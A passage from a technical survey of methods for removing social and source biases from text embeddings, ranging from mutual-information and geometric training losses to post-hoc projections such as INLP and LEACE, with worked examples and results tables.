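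$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb E_{p(z,y)}[\ln p(y\mid z)]-\mathbb E_{p(z)}\mathbb E_{p(y)}[\ln p(y\mid z)]$$

In the example with the 80% feature, the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The second gives both labels equal weight, 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2, or −0.92. CLUB is therefore 0.42, well above the true 0.19. The proof that it is never too low takes one step. Subtracting the true mutual information leaves

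$$\mathbb E_{p(y)}\bigl[\ln p(y)-\mathbb E_{p(z)}\ln p(y\mid z)\bigr]$$

This gap cannot be negative, because $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y\mid z)$ over all embeddings, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The gap is zero only when the embedding and the attribute are independent.

In practice $p(y\mid z)$ is unknown, so a second network $q$ has to learn it, and the guarantee no longer holds automatically. If $q$ gives both groups a probability of 0.5 for every text, both terms equal −0.69 and the estimate is zero, however much the embedding reveals. Cheng and colleagues proved that if $q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities in KL divergence, the learned version either remains an upper bound or is off by less than $\varepsilon$. So CLUB, like adversarial training, depends on a second network that stays accurate as the encoder changes.

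The two methods do send the encoder different signals. For two equally common groups, CLUB's penalty on a man's text is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\ln q(\text{man}\mid z)-\ln q(\text{woman}\mid z)\bigr)$$

When $q$ assigns 99% probability to the right answer, this penalty still passes back a gradient of 0.5 times the network's weight, so it avoids the vanishing gradient that occurs with gradient reversal.

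*Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2020) separates a sentence's content from its style by minimising an upper bound on the mutual information between them. FairFil uses InfoNCE and CLUB together to train a filter for embeddings that an encoder has already produced.

### Removing race from tweets

Colombo and colleagues wanted finer control than CLUB offered. They added the estimated mutual information to the ordinary task loss, with a weight $\lambda$, and derived an upper bound that corrects for errors in $q$:

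$$I(Z;Y)\le \mathbb E_Y\!\left[-\ln\!\int q(Y\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz\right]+\mathbb E_{ZY}[\ln q(Y\mid Z)]+D_\alpha\bigl(p_{ZY}\,\|\,p_Z\,q\bigr)$$

The third term is a Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence, and it grows as $q$'s predictions depart from the true labels. If $q$ always predicts 50%, the first two terms cancel, but the third is then at least as large as the true mutual information, so the bound holds. The third term is unknown, so another network estimates it by learning to distinguish real pairs of embeddings and labels from pairs whose label came from $q$. Colombo and colleagues therefore call the trained version a "surrogate" and do not claim it is a strict bound.

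They tested it on Elazar and Goldberg's two tweet tasks, with race as the attribute. Their method reduced a newly trained attacker to guessing, while task accuracy fell by about 5%. CLUB in effect produced only two kinds of result, depending on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ below 1, task accuracy hardly changed, but the attacker still reached about 60%. With larger values, the attacker fell to about 50%, but few features useful for the task remained. Adversarial training broke down when $\lambda$ exceeded 5.

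The advantage was greater with more than two groups. In an experiment on restaurant reviews with five category labels, an adversary failed at a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, while the new method still allowed gradual control. This matters for attributes such as religion, although restaurant categories are only a distant proxy for them.

In a second experiment, on rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment, separating sentiment more thoroughly from the rest made it easier to change but preserved less of the original content. A 5% loss on one task may understate the damage to a general-purpose embedding, because training preserved only what that task needed.

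### Making word vectors perpendicular to gender vectors

Geometric losses avoid estimating probabilities. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tuned encoders so that the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "nurse", would be perpendicular to those of gendered words, such as "she". For each gendered word $a$ and each layer $i$ of the encoder, they averaged the word's vectors over many sentences to get $v_i(a)$. The loss squares its inner product with the vector of each target word $t$ in each sentence $x$:

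$$L_i=\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\bigl(v_i(a)^\top E_i(t,x)\bigr)^2$$

If the vector for "she" is (0, 1) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6), their inner product is 0.6 and the penalty is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. A second loss, $L_{\text{reg}}$, helps preserve the meanings of words, including "she" itself. It is the sum of the squared distances between the old and new vectors of every word in sentences that contain a gendered word. The total loss is $0.2\,L_i+0.8\,L_{\text{reg}}$.

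The condition is stricter than fairness between two groups requires. "Nurse" would be gender-neutral if its inner products with "he" and "she" were equal. The condition requires both to be zero, which also removes from "nurse" what the two pronouns have in common, such as referring to a person.

Kaneko and Bollegala took their sentences from a news corpus: 11,023 with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a stereotyped word. They compared debiasing the first, last or all layers, and found that applying the loss to the target word in every layer worked best overall. As a control, they repeated that procedure with target and gendered words drawn at random from the combined lists. The bias columns below average the sizes of three SEAT scores, and the utility columns average five language tasks:

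| Model | Bias, before → after | Bias, random words | Utility, before → after | Utility, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 → 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 → 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 → 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 → 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 → 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 → 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 → 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 → 73.6 | 72.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT, the two models with the clearest reductions in bias, also lost about 12 points of utility. Fine-tuning with random words lowered their utility just as much, so the loss probably came from the fine-tuning procedure and not from removing gender. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these models are more sensitive to fine-tuning. For BERT, random words reduced bias almost as much as the chosen words did, so it is unclear how much of that reduction came from targeting gender.

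A second test on BERT gave a similar result. The model had to recognise that a sentence about an accountant, for example, neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence about a woman. The average probability of the correct answer, "neutral", rose from 82.3% to 87.8% after debiasing, but random words alone raised it to 85.8%.

### Aligning gender-swapped sentence pairs

He, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *MABEL*, compare pairs of sentences instead of individual words. Their training data consists of entailment pairs, in which a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis). "A man is solving an equation" implies "A man is doing maths", for example. Swapping the gendered words in both sentences gives a matching pair about a woman. If $p$ and $h$ are the embeddings of the original pair and $\hat p$ and $\hat h$ those of the swapped one, the alignment loss for $m$ pairs is

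$$\mathcal L_{\text{AL}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\cos(\hat p_i,\hat h_i)-\cos(p_i,h_i)\bigr)^2$$

If the sentences about the man have a similarity of 0.9 and those about the woman 0.7, the penalty is 0.04. The loss requires only that the link between equations and maths be no weaker for the woman, so the man's and the woman's sentences can still have different embeddings.

A contrastive loss, InfoNCE with cosine similarity, pulls each premise towards its own hypothesis and away from the others in the batch. These include the swapped hypothesis, so training moves the man's premise away from "A woman is doing maths". This preserves the difference between a man and a woman, while the alignment loss evens out its effects. An optional third loss trains the model to predict hidden words so that it keeps its general knowledge of language.

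He et al. fine-tuned BERT-base on 134,000 sentences in under eight hours on one GPU. On a version of the neutral-sentence test, the share of correct answers rose from 87.9% to 97.7%, while their run of Kaneko and Bollegala's method reached 90.6%. The StereoSet stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 56.9 and the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 50.8 (50 is ideal for both). The average score on general language tasks went from 81.8 to 82.0.

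Removing the alignment loss alone lowered the share of correct neutral answers from 98.3% to 89.0%, and removing the contrastive loss alone lowered it to 88.4%. Removing the hidden-word loss improved StereoSet's stereotype score to 51.1, but only because the model's predictions had become poor, and random choices score as unbiased. The model preferred a sensible word to an irrelevant one just 55.8% of the time, down from 84.6%.

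The benefit shrank when He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT further to predict people's occupations from their biographies. A measure of the gender gap across occupations fell only from 0.144 to 0.132. They suggest that this second round of training can reintroduce bias, and warn that good results on one bias test often don't carry over to another.

### Placing gendered texts at equal distances from a neutral one

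Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, add a neutral sentence to the comparison. Let $S^n$ be a text without any reference to gender, and $S^{a_1}$ and $S^{a_2}$ versions with the same content about a man and a woman. An encoder $f$ satisfies their fairness condition if

$$\|f(S^{a_1})-f(S^n)\|=\|f(S^{a_2})-f(S^n)\|$$

The bias loss penalises any difference. It first converts each distance into a similarity $k$ between 0 and 1, with a constant $\rho$ that sets the scale, and then compares the groups:

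$$k(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),\qquad L_{\text{bias}}=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl|k(f(S^{a_i}),f(S^n))-k(f(S^{a_j}),f(S^n))\bigr|$$

The preservation loss keeps each neutral text close to where the original encoder $f^{\text{org}}$ placed it:

$$L_{\text{rep}}=\|f(S^n)-f^{\text{org}}(S^n)\|,\qquad L=L_{\text{bias}}+\beta L_{\text{rep}}$$

Suppose the sentences "A parent is raising a child", "A father is raising a child" and "A mother is raising a child" have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.4). Because the training text mostly describes women raising children, the mother's sentence is only 0.4 from the neutral one, while the father's is 0.8 away. With $2\rho^2=1$, their similarities to the neutral sentence are 0.85 and 0.53. The bias loss counts the difference of 0.325 twice, once in each direction, for a total of 0.65. If training moves the father's sentence to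 (1, 0.6) and the mother's to (1, −0.6), both similarities become 0.70 and the bias loss is zero. The preservation loss is also zero because the neutral sentence hasn't moved.

Deng and colleagues assume that each content is equally likely to occur with each group, $P(a_1\mid C)=P(a_2\mid C)$, and prove that equal distances are then equivalent to independence between the attribute and the encoded content, once the content is fixed. Ordinary text violates this assumption, but a training set with one version of every sentence for each group satisfies it. They also model the probability of a gendered embedding as a bell curve around the neutral one. That probability depends only on distance, not direction, so the theorem does not imply that the attribute cannot be recovered from the embeddings. In the example, a classifier can still identify the father's sentence from the sign of the second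 number.

### Having a language model write the versions

Deng and colleagues produced the three versions of each sentence by giving news commentary to a language model and telling it to change only the gendered words. Gemini produced 43,221 usable sets and ChatGPT 42,930. The researchers improved the prompt over ten rounds. In each round, a program found faulty versions by counting gendered words. The researchers then corrected the faulty version the model had been most confident about and added it to the prompt as an example.

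The same word-count check found the right gender in all three versions for 83.4% of Gemini's final sets and 82.2% of ChatGPT's. It cannot detect nonsense, such as one female version's reference to "her wife and predecessor, Néstor Kirchner", who was a man.

Fine-tuning took a single pass over this data. The table compares the results with Kaneko and Bollegala's method. Bias in search is the average deviation from an even split between documents about men and women, over seven topics:

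| Encoder and training | SEAT, average size | StereoSet, stereotypes (50 is ideal) | StereoSet, sensible words | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | Bias in search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 0.36 | 59.7 | 86.3 | 55.7 | 0.16 | 72.0 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 0.24 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 52.3 | 0.24 | 66.3 |
| Equal distance, ChatGPT | 0.23 | 53.6 | 81.5 | 47.7 | 0.13 | 76.4 |
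| Equal distance, Gemini | 0.26 | 54.9 | 82.9 | 48.9 | 0.11 | 76.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, original | 0.94 | 66.2 | 89.8 | 60.2 | 0.16 | 76.9 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 0.50 | 61.8 | 82.9 | 54.8 | 0.12 | 67.5 |
| Equal distance, ChatGPT | 0.49 | 59.5 | 87.2 | 48.7 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Equal distance, Gemini | 0.38 | 58.2 | 81.4 | 49.5 | 0.10 | 77.6 |

Every bias measure improved, and utility did not fall. Deng and colleagues conclude that debiasing improved the encoders, but BERT's whole gain comes from one of the four tasks, WNLI, where its score rose from 38.0 to 56.3. Kaneko and Bollegala consider that test too small for such changes to be meaningful. On the other three tasks, the original BERT and the Gemini version both average 83.3. Scores for choosing sensible words on StereoSet fell by up to 8 points.

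The search results are uneven. At first, 50% of the documents BERT returned on child-related topics were about men. That share rose to 64% after training on Gemini's data and to 78% after training on ChatGPT's. The test has only 236 items, so a few queries could account for the increases.

The loss mattered more than the data. Kaneko and Bollegala's method scored only 70.4 for utility when given the same Gemini sentences. But using Gemini to write the swapped versions also helped. When a fixed word list supplied the swaps instead, the equal-distance loss raised BERT's bias in search to 0.29. The preservation loss was essential. With its weight $\beta$ set to 0, BERT chose a sensible word on StereoSet only 64.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% at the chosen value of 1. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5 increased this rate to 84.3%, but the stereotype score also rose, from 54.9 to 57.6.

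### Whether to erase the attribute or equalise its effect

Deng and colleagues argue that the embedding of a text about a father raising a child should still contain the information that the parent is a father. The invented vectors show what this means for search:

| Encoder | Father's text | Mother's text | Query about a parent: cosine with father's, mother's | Query about a father: cosine with father's, mother's |
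|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.8) | (1, −0.4) | 0.78, 0.93 | 1.00, 0.49 |
| Equalised | (1, 0.6) | (1, −0.6) | 0.86, 0.86 | 1.00, 0.47 |
| Erased | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Equalising and erasing both stop the search engine from favouring mothers when the query says only "parent". But after erasing, someone looking for advice for fathers is as likely to get texts about mothers as texts about fathers.

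Erasure is better when another system will learn from the embeddings. Deng and colleagues themselves give the example of a set of medical reports in which only women have colds. A classifier trained on it may link women to colds even when the embeddings treat both genders equally. A classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn a similar link between gender and hiring, because equalised embeddings still reveal who is a woman. If gender were erased, the classifier would have nothing to base the link on. Equalising is better for search, where users ask about fathers and mothers.

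Deng and colleagues' losses do not enforce their aim, because both would also be zero if all three sentences had the vector (1, 0). Their plots of BERT's embeddings show male and female texts in separate clusters before training and mixed together afterwards, so the encoder may have lost more gender information than they intended. They tested for bias and for performance on ordinary tasks, but did not test whether the father is still recognisable.

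Research on language models suggests that it is difficult to remove stereotypes while keeping facts. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) argue in *Dual Debiasing* that factual gender is worth keeping because a model needs it to continue "The king laughed because" with "he", or to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. They measured how strongly stereotypes and factual gender each influenced Llama 3 8B's choice of pronoun. Ordinary erasure reduced the influence of stereotypes by 68% and that of factual gender by 53%. Their version, which spares directions that carry mostly factual gender, reduced them by 47% and 37%, so it preserved more factual gender but also left more of the stereotypes. On a coreference test, both versions halved the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasure would leave factual gender intact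 if the two kinds of information occupied perpendicular directions and were independent given the model's vectors, but they consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found that gender stereotypes and factual knowledge of gender were closely entangled in Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. The parts of Llama that produced stereotyped answers about gender were enough by themselves to answer factual questions too. Disabling the neurons most responsible for stereotypes made both models much worse at factual gender, such as using "she" for a sister. Some bias benchmarks scored this damage as an improvement.

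The entanglement may depend partly on the method. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that two standard erasure methods and a variant designed to preserve factual gender all greatly reduced a language model's reliance on stereotypes. The standard methods also greatly reduced its reliance on factual gender, while the variant maintained or increased it. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) attributes over-debiasing to applying one fixed transformation to every word, whether or not the word's gender matters in the sentence.

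### Newer losses for predictions, images and data sources

Recent work extends both approaches. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) equalises a language model's predictions without a neutral text. It takes $n$ prompts that differ only in the demographic term, with next-word probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and penalises how far each departs from their average:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{JSD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\text{KL}}\Bigl(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\Bigr)$$

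Suppose the only possible next words are "engineer" and "nurse". If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after a prompt about a man but 0.5 each after one about a woman, the loss is 0.10. The formula works for any number of groups, so it can be used for religion and race. But the loss would also penalise a model for continuing "The man said that" with "he" and "The woman said that" with "she", so the prompts must be ones where the group should not affect the next word.

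*LightFair* (2025) applies the equal-distance condition to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The embedding of a neutral prompt, such as "Photo portrait of a doctor", should be equally far from the average embeddings of images of male and female doctors. Among 80 occupations, those with a larger difference between these distances had stronger gender bias in their generated images. Fine-tuning only a small set of weights added to the text encoder took a quarter of the training effort of earlier methods. To protect image quality, the system uses the debiased encoder only in the later steps of generation.

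For search, *BiMa* (2025) splits the embedding of a video caption into a content part and a bias part, and matches only the content part with the video. *REZE* (2026) addresses a non-social attribute, the dataset that a training example came from. It takes the relation between paired texts as the original encoder represents it, shrinks the component tied to the dataset, and uses the result as a fixed target. The encoder then trains on InfoNCE plus a penalty for departing from that target:

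$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\alpha\cdot\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(1-\cos(r_i,\hat r_i)\bigr)$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch, $r_i$ the current relation and $\hat r_i$ the target. To use the method, developers need to know only which dataset each pair came from, and those who combine several datasets already know this.

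## Removing bias directions from finished embeddings

The simplest post-hoc filters find the direction along which, for example, texts about men and women differ, and remove each finished vector's component along it. Applying such a filter takes one matrix multiplication per text, but finding the right direction is hard.

### Finding and subtracting a direction

The usual starting point is a list of word pairs that differ mainly in the attribute, such as "he" and "she". Subtracting each pair's average from both of its vectors leaves only what distinguishes the two words. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these remainders $d_i$ vary most, which is the vector $g$ of length 1 that maximises

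$$\sum_i (d_i\cdot g)^2$$

PCA can also supply a second direction perpendicular to the first, then a third, and so on. The first $k$ directions form the bias subspace, and debiasing subtracts a vector's component in it:

$$v'=v-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(v\cdot g_j)\,g_j$$

An example in three dimensions shows the steps. Let "he" be (1, 0.5, 1) and "she" (−1, −0.5, 1), and let "man" be (0.2, 1.1, 1) and "woman" (−0.2, −1.1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0, 1), so the remainders are ±(1, 0.5, 0) and ±(0.2, 1.1, 0). PCA gives $g$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which accounts for 80% of their variation. If "engineer" is (1, 0.5, 2), its component along $g$ is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Subtracting it leaves (0.4, −0.3, 2), with these cosine similarities:

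| "Engineer" | he | she | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| After subtraction | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The bias is gone on average, but it remains within each pair because neither pair differs exactly along $g$. "Engineer" is still nearer to "he" than to "she", and is now nearer to "woman" than to "man".

### Hard debiasing

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) met the same problem in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences between the vectors in ten pairs, from she–he to Mary–John, and the first principal component explained most of the variation. But the differences were far from parallel. Words such as "man" and "grandfather" are also verbs with other meanings, each pair carries its own stereotypes, and word counts from any finite corpus are noisy.

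Their method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, "neutralize", subtracts the gender component from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", are exempt. The second step, "equalize", adjusts the pairs themselves. It gives both words of a pair the same vector outside the gender direction, and components of equal size and opposite sign along it. If $\mu$ is the pair's average, the subscript $g$ marks the part of a vector along the gender direction, and $\nu=\mu-\mu_g$, each word $w$ becomes

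$$w'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{\|w_g-\mu_g\|}$$

The square root keeps the length at 1. In the example, "engineer" then has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with all four words. The formula subtracts $\mu_g$ because the two words of a pair can lie on the same side of zero. In the Google News vectors, both "male" and "female" had a component towards the female end, perhaps because people write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". Without the subtraction, the formula would have given the two words identical vectors.

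Bolukbasi and colleagues also estimated how much of the similarity between two neutral words came from gender by removing the gender component from both and measuring how much their similarity fell. For "receptionist" and "softball", they estimated 67%. Subtracting the component along $g$ from the embeddings removes this share too, but it leaves any similarity that comes from shared gender associations $g$ doesn't capture.

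Equalizing can remove useful distinctions. For example, "grandfather" loses the legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. Soft debiasing, a gentler version, uses a linear transformation that shrinks the gender component of neutral words while changing the similarities between all words as little as possible.

### More than two groups, and whole sentences

Manzini and colleagues extended the method to race and religion by replacing word pairs with larger sets, such as church, synagogue and mosque. They subtracted each set's average from its members and ran PCA on the differences. Three groups generally need two directions because three points rarely lie on one line. The resulting subspace has no end that corresponds to Muslims or Christians, so it measures how strongly a word is biased but not towards which group.

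Hard debiasing raised MAC, a measure of distance between group words and stereotypes, from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. Soft debiasing raised it more for race (to 0.985) and less for religion (to 0.894). MAC does not compare the groups with one another, so these figures do not show that the groups ended up more equal. The effect on utility was small and mixed. Using the religion-debiased vectors lowered the score of a system that labels parts of speech by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the score of one that recognises names by 0.010. The word lists came from American studies and may not suit other countries.

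No word list can cover every sentence an encoder might receive, so Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) put the word pairs into real sentences. Their method, Sent-Debias, proposed in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, takes sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit, film reviews, a television comedy and spoken opinion videos, and swaps the group words in each, so that "his fans walked out" is paired with "her fans walked out". It then runs PCA on the embeddings of these sentences to find the bias subspace, and subtracts it. Liang and colleagues found that varied natural sentences reduced bias more than bland templates like "This is a man."

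One version of the formula subtracts the average embedding of all male sentences from the embedding of each male sentence, and does the same for female sentences. Taken literally, this would remove the average difference between the two groups, so PCA would find directions of topic or style. The average has to be taken within each male-female pair, as in hard debiasing.

Liang and colleagues skipped the equalize step because nobody can list all the sentences that would need it. On the SEAT test for associating men's names with careers and women's with family, subtraction changed BERT's effect size from 0.477 to −0.096. In a copy of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, it changed the effect size from 0.036 to −0.109, reversing a negligible association and tripling its size. A developer should therefore measure the bias of the vectors in use before subtracting anything.

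### Learning the directions from labelled examples

People who choose word pairs find only the differences that occur to them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), needs embeddings labelled with the attribute. With two groups it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, and $w$ is the vector of those weights.
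2. Project every embedding onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Each round deletes one direction, and the finished filter is a single matrix that deletes them all.

Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 15,000 GloVe words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could at first tell the two biased groups apart perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removing directions. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, the differences within Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs, lowered it only to 80.7%. The vectors' agreement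 with human judgements of word similarity improved from 0.373 to 0.489. A small neural network could still identify the gender label 85% of the time, because the method protects only against linear classifiers.

INLP can remove much more than the attribute it targets. For example, four texts could describe a woman in engineering, a man in engineering, a woman in nursing and a man in nursing, each with an embedding of two numbers. The first number is 1 for engineering and −1 for nursing. The second is the first plus 1 for a woman, or minus 1 for a man. The texts about women are then (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and those about men are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The best linear classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives 1 for women and −1 for men. After projection onto this classifier's nullspace, the texts about women still average (0.5, 0.5) and those about men (−0.5, −0.5), so a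 second classifier can predict gender better than chance. Removing the second classifier's direction as well turns all four embeddings into (0, 0), which erases the topic along with gender.

One projection would have been enough, because the women's original texts average (0, 1) and the men's (0, −1). Deleting the second number makes the two averages equal and keeps the topic. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested a single projection along the difference between the group averages on the same word vectors. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP produced better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed, so the extra rounds were probably not removing subtler forms of the attribute.

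### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. Let $z$ be 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let $p$ be the share of texts with $z=1$. The covariance between the embedding and the attribute is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)=p(1-p)\bigl(\mathbb E[x\mid z=1]-\mathbb E[x\mid z=0]\bigr)$$

so it is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average embedding. Suppose they do. A linear classifier's score $b+w\cdot x$ then also has the same average, $c$, in both groups. Standard training losses are convex, meaning that the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the constant $c$ would therefore do at least as well. No linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the embedding and gives everyone the same answer.

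The proof works in the other direction too, so a linear filter defeats all such classifiers only if it makes the group averages equal. Many filters meet this condition, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the embeddings least:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding. The matrix $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the embeddings' covariance matrix, "whitens" them, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. With two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

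$$r(x)=x-s\;\frac{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s},\qquad s=\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)$$

The fraction estimates the attribute from the embedding, and the filter then moves the embedding along the difference between the group averages in proportion to that estimate. Ordinary projection uses the same direction for both jobs. In the four-text example, which Belrose and colleagues use without the topics, the gender signal is the second number minus the first. There $s$ is (0, 0.5) and the fraction is twice the signal, so the filter subtracts exactly the signal from the second number:

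| Text | Original | INLP, two rounds | Projection along the mean difference | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, engineering | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man, engineering | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, nursing | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, nursing | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

LEACE uses the first number to restore the part of the second that concerned topic rather than gender. It makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, of any filter that multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. This holds even if the distance weights some directions more than others. It does not guarantee the smallest loss of utility, because a small change can still affect a particular task.

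LEACE requires labelled examples to fit but not to apply. Its formula uses only averages and covariances, so a program can compute it in one pass over the data. In a test on 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### What the guarantee leaves open

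Both methods have results on the same collection of online biographies, where a classifier predicts a person's profession from BERT's embedding. The gap column shows how far the classifier's success rate differs between men and women of the same profession, as a root mean square over all professions:

| Filter | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 rounds | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, classifier not retrained | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
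| LEACE, classifier retrained | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

LEACE reduced accuracy less, but most of its benefit disappeared when Belrose and colleagues trained a new profession classifier on the filtered vectors. This matters to any company that supplies vectors for others to build on. The benefit probably disappeared because LEACE makes the vectors for men and women the same on average over the whole collection, while the gap is measured within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

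Sometimes no filter can do both. Suppose that recruiters rated 60% of men and 40% of women suitable for a job, and that the filtered vectors of suitable and unsuitable candidates average $m_1$ and $m_0$. If gender made no difference to the average within either category, the difference between men's and women's overall averages would be

$$(0.6\,m_1+0.4\,m_0)-(0.4\,m_1+0.6\,m_0)=0.2\,(m_1-m_0)$$

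LEACE forces this to zero, so $m_1$ would have to equal $m_0$, and no linear classifier could learn suitability. A filter that removes gender overall must therefore either destroy that signal or leave gender detectable among candidates with the same rating. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved the general result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and confirmed it on photographs of celebrities, where four image encoders all still leaked attributes within task categories after LEACE. Their variant instead equalises the averages within each category. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage within categories. Fitting it requires task labels as well as attribute labels, and the attribute remains predictable to the extent that the task label predicts it.

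The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the filter, because new texts have slightly different averages and texts of a new kind may have very different ones. It doesn't cover every decision rule either. For example, one number in the filtered vectors might be 1, 1 and −2 for three women and −1, −1 and 2 for three men. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression gives it no weight, but the rule "positive means woman" is right for four of the six.

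### Erasing source and language from documents

Linear erasure works for any labeled attribute, and a document's source and language are usually recorded. Either can dominate the similarity between embeddings. For example, when a political scientist clusters senators' tweets together with bill summaries, some clusters contain mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries, regardless of topic. To correct this, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to embeddings from ten encoders in *The Medium Is Not the Message*.

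They used two kinds of test. In the first, they clustered American bills, executive orders and newspaper articles into 21 groups and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main topic. In the second, each document had a counterpart on the same event from another source or in another language, and they measured Recall@1, how often a search found the counterpart first. The table shows two encoders, the small English-language MiniLM and the multilingual E5-large:

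| Documents | Erased | Measure | MiniLM | E5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | Source | Purity | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.224 → 0.373 |
| Bills, orders and newspapers | Source | Purity | 0.269 → 0.411 | 0.211 → 0.297 |
| US Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | Recall@1 | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.209 → 0.381 |
| News, English and other languages | Language | Recall@1 | 0.150 → 0.277 | 0.436 → 0.592 |
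| Swiss court cases, German and Italian | Language | Recall@1 | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.175 → 0.826 |
| Swiss court cases, French and Italian | Language | Recall@1 | 0.040 → 0.260 | 0.831 → 0.983 |

Erasure produced the largest gain for E5-large on the German and Italian summaries. The encoder evidently represented the two languages in much the same way apart from a shift, which erasure removed. MiniLM's score on the same pair stayed near zero, because a filter cannot make up for a language the encoder has not learned. Across the paired collections, erasure helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the embeddings' variation (correlation 0.79).

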